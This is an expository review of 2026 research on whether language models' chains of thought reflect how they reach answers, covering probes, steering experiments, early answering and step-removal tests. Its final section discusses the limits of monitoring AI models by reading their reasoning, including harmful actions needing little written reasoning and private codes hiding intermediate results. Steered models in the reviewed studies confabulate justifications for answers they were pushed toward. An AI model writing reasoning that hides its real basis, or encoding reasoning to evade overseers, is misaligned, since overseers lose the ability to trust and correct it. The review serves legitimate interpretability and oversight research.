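You can train a probe on the last token of the prompt to find out what a model has worked out before it reasons in writing. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) did this with five ordinary chat models: Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). Each model answered yes-or-no questions from four tasks, with 500 questions used to train the probe and 500 to test it. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the activations at the colon.

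Cox and colleagues also replaced the chains of thought that preceded correct answers with dots, or with versions edited to support the wrong answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC | Average gain from a chain (points) | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Whether an action is acceptable | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
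| Whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Cox and colleagues conclude that probes work best on tasks where chain-of-thought helps least. The top two tasks in the table fit this conclusion, but chain-of-thought helped as much on the sports task as on logical deduction, and probes worked much better on the sports task. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points on logical deduction, more than any other model, and also had the best probe for that task.

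The results for dots show that a model can answer correctly without a chain even when a probe predicts its answer poorly. On logical deduction, the models kept at least 80% of their correct answers without a chain, yet the probes only partly predicted their answers. The models may have worked out the answer in the few passes after the colon, or stored it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

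Even when a probe can read the answer before the chain of thought is written, the chain can still change it. On the anachronisms task, probes predicted the answer nearly perfectly, but a misleading chain changed more than half of the answers in every model.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied the same approach to reasoning models deciding whether to call a software tool. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Before the first reasoning token, their probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.90 in the other. This fits Datta and colleagues' finding that models almost always choose the same tool with or without reasoning. However, some When2Call prompts list no tools at all, so the probes could sometimes predict the decision from the prompt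 even if the model had not yet computed one.

### Why linear probes fail in one study and work in two

Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues used linear probes, which read the activations at a single token. *Reasoning Theater* also tested a linear probe, but it averaged only 32% on MMLU-Redux, where guessing gives 25%. The studies were measuring different things, so these results don't contradict each other.

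One difference between the linear probes that succeeded and the one that failed is their position. The successful probes specialised in the last token of the prompt, where the model has read the whole question and is about to reply. The one that failed had to work at every token of a long chain, and most of those tokens have little to do with the final answer. An attention probe can use the earlier tokens that do. Accuracy also varied with position for Esakkiraja and colleagues, whose probes became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end.

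The tasks also differ. In a yes-or-no task, an idea such as "impossible" corresponds to the same answer in every question. On MMLU, option B might be a date in one question and a chemical in the next, so a linear probe can only succeed if the model represents the letter or its place in the list. Han, Kim and Jeon used a probe at the end of MMLU prompts to predict the position of the chosen option, and it scored 26.6%, barely above guessing. Position in the chain therefore can't be the whole explanation.

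Longer reasoning makes both problems worse, because a single probe has more positions to cover and the model has more chances to change its answer. The chat models usually wrote a few sentences, and chains before a tool decision averaged about 160 to 1,060 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 30,000 tokens.

### Changing the answer by steering

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe detects, researchers can steer the model by adding a vector to its activations. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude by replacing one concept with another.

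Cox and colleagues added multiples of the probe's direction at every token after the prompt, pushing the models towards the answer they hadn't given. As a control, they used random vectors of the same length at right angles to it. The probe's direction flipped more answers in every model and task, and its advantage was clearest in the two largest models. The share of answers flipped by the random vectors levelled off at around half, as you would expect if the model's choice between the two options no longer depended on the question.

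They used GPT-5-mini to sort the flipped answers by what had gone wrong in the reasoning:

- In confabulation, the model invents a false fact that supports the new answer. Asked whether Lionel Messi could plausibly have shot a free throw, a steered model wrote that he is a basketball player and answered "yes".
- In non-entailment, the facts are right but the answer doesn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.
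- In hallucination, the facts are wrong and the answer doesn't follow from them either.

In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, the judge classified 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, 108 as hallucination and five as sound. Those last five must be mistakes, because all the answers were wrong. Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation takes intact reasoning, since the model has to find a false fact that fits. That's reasonable for those cases, but more than half of the sample was incoherent, and stronger steering made incoherence more common.

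Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the tool decisions in both directions. These are the shares of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting, out of 100 examples each:

| Model and benchmark | From calling a tool to not calling one | From not calling a tool to calling one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

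The abstract gives a range of 7–79%, although the weakest setting flipped only 3% in one case. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect.

When steering made a model call a tool, the chain often justified the call. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music when it wasn't steered, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other models judged these chains. On When2Call, they agreed about 58 of Qwen3-4B's flips to a tool call, and classed 53 of those as relying on invented facts or intentions. Steering away from a tool more often produced long hesitation.

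### What steering leaves open

These experiments don't show that the model's answer was fixed before it began to write. Both teams took the vector from activations before the chain of thought, but they kept adding it while the model wrote. The vector could have acted on the model's original leaning, on each step of the reasoning, or directly on the words of the answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the model states its answer.

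The tool-call results suggest that some of the steering effect goes through the chain. With thinking off, the strongest steering flipped 18% and 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on When2Call, compared with 49% and 62% with thinking on. If the chain only justified a decision the model had already made, turning thinking off should have made little difference.

Steering also had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried. Even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9, steering flipped hardly any answers. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. But the weak effect may instead come from the steering method, since Esakkiraja and colleagues didn't steer this model because they thought its architecture needed a different technique.

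To see what the vector represents, Cox and colleagues converted their probe directions into the vocabulary items they most resemble. Many were gibberish, but "impossible" appeared for anachronisms in several models, and "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" appeared for social behaviour. They think the probes find concepts that determine the answer in context, rather than a stored message like "my answer is A".

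If so, steering may change how the model interprets the question. A model steered towards "unacceptable" could misread a harmless action as wrong, then reason normally from that misreading to a wrong answer. The chain of thought would look like an excuse for a decision made in advance, even though the reasoning had produced the answer.

A concept can still be the result of reasoning. To represent the iPhone at Iwo Jima as impossible, the model has to connect the phone with the date of the battle while it reads the question. The near-perfect probes on anachronisms could be detecting that connection, or only the word "iPhone". Testing the probes on the same phone in a sentence set in 1945 and another set in 2015 would help distinguish the two.

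## Does an unchanged answer mean the reasoning did no work?

An unchanged answer doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect. A model that gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought may have been able to answer directly, but it may also have guessed correctly by chance, chosen the same letter twice because it is biased towards that letter, or copied an answer that was already in the text. Researchers can test for these other explanations, and the evidence that models don't need a chain of thought for many multiple-choice questions holds up fairly well.

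A model that doesn't need its chain may still use it, though. The models that Cox and colleagues tested, for example, could usually spot anachronisms without a chain, yet a misleading chain often changed their answers. Early answering addresses only the first of three questions that *Drop the Act* (2026) separates: whether a model keeps writing after you could already get its answer, whether the written steps imply the answer, and whether those steps caused the computation behind it.

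### Matches by chance

A blind guess among four options matches the final answer about a quarter of the time. To correct for this, suppose that on a share *p* of the questions the model can already give its eventual answer, and that it guesses at random on the rest. The share of matches is then

*m* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/4

so *p* = (*m* − 0.25)/0.75. If 60% of the answers match, *p* is about 47%. Datta and colleagues found that the answer never changed in 50–68% of multiple-choice chains, which this formula lowers to 33–57%. That is probably too large a correction, because a lucky guess would also have to survive every later interruption to count as unchanged.

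But real models don't guess evenly. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) used three families of open models to repeat part of Lanham and colleagues' work. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, gave the same answer with and without a chain on all 500 ARC Easy questions, but only 23% of its answers were right. It seems to have picked the same letter almost every time. On TruthfulQA, where the correct option was always A, it scored 100% with direct answers, but 26% after the researchers shuffled the options.

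A good way to remove this bias is to list the options in a different order for the two answers and check whether the model picks the same content. On ARC Easy, reordering the options lowered the Pythia model's match rate from 100% to 25%. Llama 2 70B's rate only fell from 92% to 89%, so the larger model really was giving the same answer twice.

For their main results, Bentham and colleagues used a different correction, dividing the share of matches by how often the model picks the same letter in two direct answers with the options in different orders. A model that always says A scores 100%/100% = 1, while one that always finds the right option scores about 100%/25% = 4, because the right option keeps its letter only a quarter of the time. The score is useful for ranking models, but it isn't the share of questions on which the chain was redundant.

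Letter preferences can also produce a pattern like the one Lanham and colleagues saw across model sizes, where mid-sized models changed their answers most. On ARC Challenge, the share of answers that Pythia models left unchanged fell from nearly 100% at 70 million parameters to 16% at 1.4 billion, then rose to 34% at 2.8 billion. All of these models were close to guessing, so the pattern can't reflect how well they reasoned. On ARC Easy, Llama 2's share of unchanged answers rose with model size, from 76% to 83% to 92%, and so did its accuracy.

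After the correction, accuracy and the share of matching answers were closely related across models and tasks (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect straight line). Bentham and colleagues therefore warn against using matches to measure whether a chain reflects the model's reasoning. Part of the relationship is arithmetic, because two correct answers to the same question must match. Llama 2 70B answered about 92% of ARC Easy questions correctly both with and without a chain, so at least 84% of its answers had to match. On an easy test, a high match rate adds little to what direct accuracy already shows.

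### A guess that the chain confirms

An early answer can also match the final one because the model already gave it a slightly higher probability than the others. Suppose that before reasoning, the model gives option B a probability of 30% and the other options 25%, 25% and 20%. After reasoning, it gives B 97%. It chooses B both times, so the chain counts as redundant, even though the model barely favoured B before writing it.

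*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting questions. When forced to answer without reasoning, the model gave its usual answer on 67% of the main test questions and 56% of those from early 2026. But its forced answers were spread over several candidates, and reasoning made it settle more firmly on one, which improved accuracy by only 1.9 points on the main test. When the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the candidates, so the model lacked knowledge that more reasoning couldn't supply.

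Reading each option's probability, not just the chosen option, helps identify these weak preferences. *Reasoning Theater* does this by converting the model's scores for the four letters into probabilities. On many MMLU-Redux questions, the paper's probe was confident throughout the chain, which a slight preference can't explain.

But high confidence doesn't mean the answer is right. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, compared the effort settings of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Answers from completed low- and medium-effort chains were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers from high-effort chains cut at the same length. However, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 in 21–36% of the completed cases, compared with 0.2–12% of the interrupted ones. Finishing a chain can make a model almost certain of a wrong answer, so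 a rise in confidence shows that the chain affected the model but not that it helped.

An unchanged wrong answer also doesn't show that the model had stopped considering alternatives. Carlon and colleagues took unfinished chains from which a Qwen model gave a wrong answer, then let the model continue reasoning at length. It ended with the same wrong answer in 36–56% of cases and corrected itself in 27–38%.

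### Copying an answer from the text

Models are rarely forced to answer in normal use, and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) points out that a request for only the answer may make the model process the question differently. Carlon and colleagues found little sign of this once a chain was complete, since forced answers agreed with the model's normal ones at least 98% of the time. When they replaced unfinished chains with reasoning from other questions, accuracy fell by about 18 points for both models they tested, so the forced answers depended on what the chain contained.

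But the model could be using that content either to continue the calculation or to copy an answer that the chain had already stated. *The Last Word Often Wins* tests for copying using finished solutions to GSM8K problems, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 97% to 21% when the last third of the solution contained errors, but errors in the first or middle third did not lower it. After the researcher removed the answer line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points instead of 76, so the last steps had seemed essential mainly because they contained the answer.

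Another test combined correct or incorrect reasoning with a correct or incorrect answer line. These are Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracies:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The model usually repeated the answer line regardless of the reasoning. It also did this with chains it had written itself. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer at the end of the chain 59% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the same answer came before the question.

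Larger models copied less. In the same format, Qwen 2.5-14B followed the wrong answer 6% of the time and the 32B version 1%. The paper also reports 100% for the 7B model, but with a more forceful wrong ending. Size isn't the only factor, because the newer Qwen3-14B followed the wrong answer 48% of the time.

The paper presents its results as a challenge to Lanham and colleagues' method, but in that method the model wrote a new ending to the chain after each planted mistake. In the GSM8K experiment, the original ending stayed in place unless the researcher changed it. Copying is therefore a bigger problem for studies that give the model a complete chain.

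In an early-answering test, if the partial chain already contains "12", a forced answer of 12 shows that the chain has reached the answer, but not that the model could produce it without that text. With no chain at all, the model has nothing to copy, so this condition best tests what it can do in a single pass.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly distinguishes between needing a chain and being constrained by a wrong one. Cutting a chain tests whether the model needs it, while planting an error tests whether the model will follow that error to a wrong answer.

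### Why studies disagree about early answers

*The Last Word Often Wins* also stopped two small models after each step of their own chains on 200 GSM8K problems and asked for the answer. These are the percentages they got right:

| Steps kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 1.5 | 2 | 14 | 27 | 24 | 56 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 49 |

Dividing the accuracy after one step by the accuracy with the full chain gives 3.5% for the smaller model and 4.1% for the larger one. The paper's claim that the answer was available early in fewer than 5% of cases comes from these ratios. Each is based on about four correct answers, and the confidence intervals reach 8.8% and 10%.

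*Reasoning Theater*, by contrast, found that DeepSeek-R1's answer could often be predicted from the start of its chain of thought. But that model is far larger, and the questions were multiple-choice and mostly tested recall. The studies also measured different things. If a model favors the same wrong option from beginning to end, it counts as having answered early when the measure is agreement with its final choice, but not when the measure is correctness.

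The figures for the small Qwen models are probably too low as well. Kurtulush's scores for Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K were much higher, both with a chain and without one. The prompts may have failed to draw out some answers the model could give, or the program that read the answers may have missed them. Even so, in both experiments the model needed its chain for most of these problems.

On MMLU-Pro, a model can do much more without reasoning. Carlon and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B got 50.4% of the questions right with no reasoning, 60.0% when its reasoning was stopped at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.8% with the full chain. Most of these questions have ten options, so guessing explains little of the 50.4%. The full chain added 26 points, so a model can answer many questions on a test directly and still need a chain for others.

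### When the token limit changes the result

A limit on output length can create an effect that disappears when the limit is high enough. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model answered the question 210 times, under five system prompts, with thinking on or off.

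Thinking appeared to help only when the token limit cut some runs short. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model recommended walking in 45–95% of the thinking runs, depending on the system prompt, compared with 85–100% of the runs without thinking. But 35 of the thinking runs gave no recommendation, and 31 of those had run out of tokens in the middle of a thought. Jo repeated all the thinking runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and every run finished. The model then recommended walking in 85–100% of them.

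In this case, the token limit made reasoning look more useful than it was. In an early-answering study, it could have the opposite effect. Suppose a model would change its answer after 6,000 tokens of reasoning but has to stop at 4,000. Researchers who treat the answer at 4,000 tokens as final will miss the change, and the model will seem to have settled early. Jo's experiment used one question and one model, so it doesn't show how common such errors are, but it gives researchers a reason to check for unfinished chains before comparing answers.

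### Finishing early and knowing early

A model that writes more after settling on its answer can look as if it settled sooner. Suppose two models both fix their answers after 300 tokens, but one writes 1,000 tokens in total and the other writes 400. The share of the chain that comes after the answer is fixed is 70% for the first model and 25% for the second.

Carlon and colleagues address a related problem by separating finished runs from runs that a researcher interrupts. At 512 tokens, gpt-oss models on low or medium effort were 2.8 to 19 points more accurate than on high effort. Most of this advantage came from questions where the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort one was still reasoning. Where both were unfinished, the differences were small and could have been due to chance, so the unfinished reasoning at lower effort wasn't clearly better.

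Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and give priority to an early answer, which raised its MMLU-Pro accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. The share of runs that had already finished with a correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But accuracy also rose by 2.7 points on questions where neither the run with the instruction nor the run without it had finished, so the instruction improved the partial reasoning a little as well.

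Chains that are still running at a late cutoff are also an unusual group. On GPQA-Diamond, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's chains were unfinished at 8,192 tokens, and these were probably on the harder questions. If a study drops chains as they finish, its later forced answers will tend to be on harder questions than its earlier ones. The model could then seem to make no progress even if every chain was improving.

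### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested individual steps instead of cutting off the end of the chain. They asked a model to think step by step, split its response into sentences, and then asked the question again with one sentence missing. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of steps that lead to the original answer when the model gets only that step and the question. They combine the two into a score:

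score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose a six-step chain has two steps that change the answer when removed and one step that is enough by itself to produce the answer. Necessity is 2/6 and sufficiency is 1/6, so the score is 2/6 × (1 − 1/6) = 0.28. A score near 1 means the answer depends on many separate steps.

The study tested 16 models on up to six tasks. The results below are for two of those tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and solving GSM8K problems.

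| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Grok-4 Fast, reasoning off | 7.2% | 89.7% | 6.5% | 40.1% |
| Grok-4 Fast, reasoning on | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
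| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that training with reinforcement learning makes models depend on their reasoning steps, and that producing thinking tokens alone does not. Their evidence is weak. The DeepSeek-R1 models they tested were smaller models trained on R1's outputs, not R1 itself. Grok's developer hadn't disclosed how it was trained, so they classed it as lacking reinforcement learning based on how it behaved in the test.

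The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. A review is either positive or negative, so guessing would match the model's original answer about half the time. Given the review and one step, o4-mini supposedly matched it only 1.6% of the time. Most of its replies probably contained no readable answer, and the scoring counted them as changes. One possible cause is the token limit, which for this model also covers hidden reasoning and may have run out before the model could answer.

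An error of this kind did affect another result. The program that read the answers on a news-classification task often picked the wrong category, which gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73%. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program, necessity fell to 3.5%. Unreadable or misread answers tend to raise necessity, so the low figures in the table are more reliable than the high ones.

### Why low necessity can be misleading

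A chain can be essential even if the model can do without any one of its steps. The wage problem from GSM8K shows how. Its chain contains four calculations:

1. 8 × 18 = 144
2. 2 × 27 = 54
3. 144 + 54 = 198
4. 5 × 198 = 990

If you remove the first step, the third still contains 144, and if you remove the third, the fourth still contains 198. If you remove the fourth, the model only has to multiply 198 by 5, which it may be able to do in a single pass. Necessity could therefore be zero even for a model that can't solve the problem without a chain.

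This would explain why DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on GSM8K was 55 points higher with a chain of thought, although removing a step changed its answer only 3.6% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern scaffolding and describe the steps as interchangeable, but the steps in the wage problem aren't. Each one repeats earlier results, so when a step is removed, its result still appears in the remaining text.

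They argue that redundancy can't explain the lowest figures. They reason that if a model had *k* independent routes to its answer, removing a step would disrupt at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity could be no higher than 1/*k*. They take GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews to mean that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. However, their inequality gives a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum. Two routes are enough to make necessity zero, because when you remove a step from one, the other still leads to the answer. Here the model can easily find a second route, since the prompt still contains the review.

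Low necessity shows that the question and the remaining steps were enough to produce the answer, but it doesn't show how the model originally reached it. High necessity shows that the removed text mattered, provided the model still gave a readable answer. To find out whether the model needs a chain at all, you have to remove the whole chain.

### Consequences for people who read chains

People who oversee a model by reading its chain of thought can expect to learn most when the task requires one. Korbak and colleagues argue that on sufficiently hard tasks, a model has to use its chain as working memory, so some of its reasoning must appear in the text. The necessity theorem supports this for long serial tasks. Increases in model depth haven't changed this much, since even GPT-6 Astra is at most about twice as deep as GPT-4, according to OpenAI's chief scientist.

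When a task doesn't require a chain of thought, the text may only accompany a decision that the model could make without it. For example, models usually choose the same software tool with or without written reasoning. A single harmful action, such as deleting a file, may need no more written reasoning than choosing a tool does, so a harmless-looking chain is weak evidence that the action is safe. A long plan that depends on many intermediate results would be harder to carry out unless the model wrote some of them down.

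Even a chain that the model needs can leave out something important. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain complete if, once you know the chain, the prompt adds little information about the answer. Suppose a prompt hints that option B is correct, and the model follows the hint but writes an argument for B that never mentions the hint. The chain leads to B, and changing the chain might change the answer, but a reader wouldn't learn why the model favoured B. Similarly, a model may have to write down the intermediate results of a hard calculation, but the chain may not show what the model will use them for.

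The chain also has to be readable. If a model wrote its intermediate results in a private code, an overseer would learn almost nothing from them.
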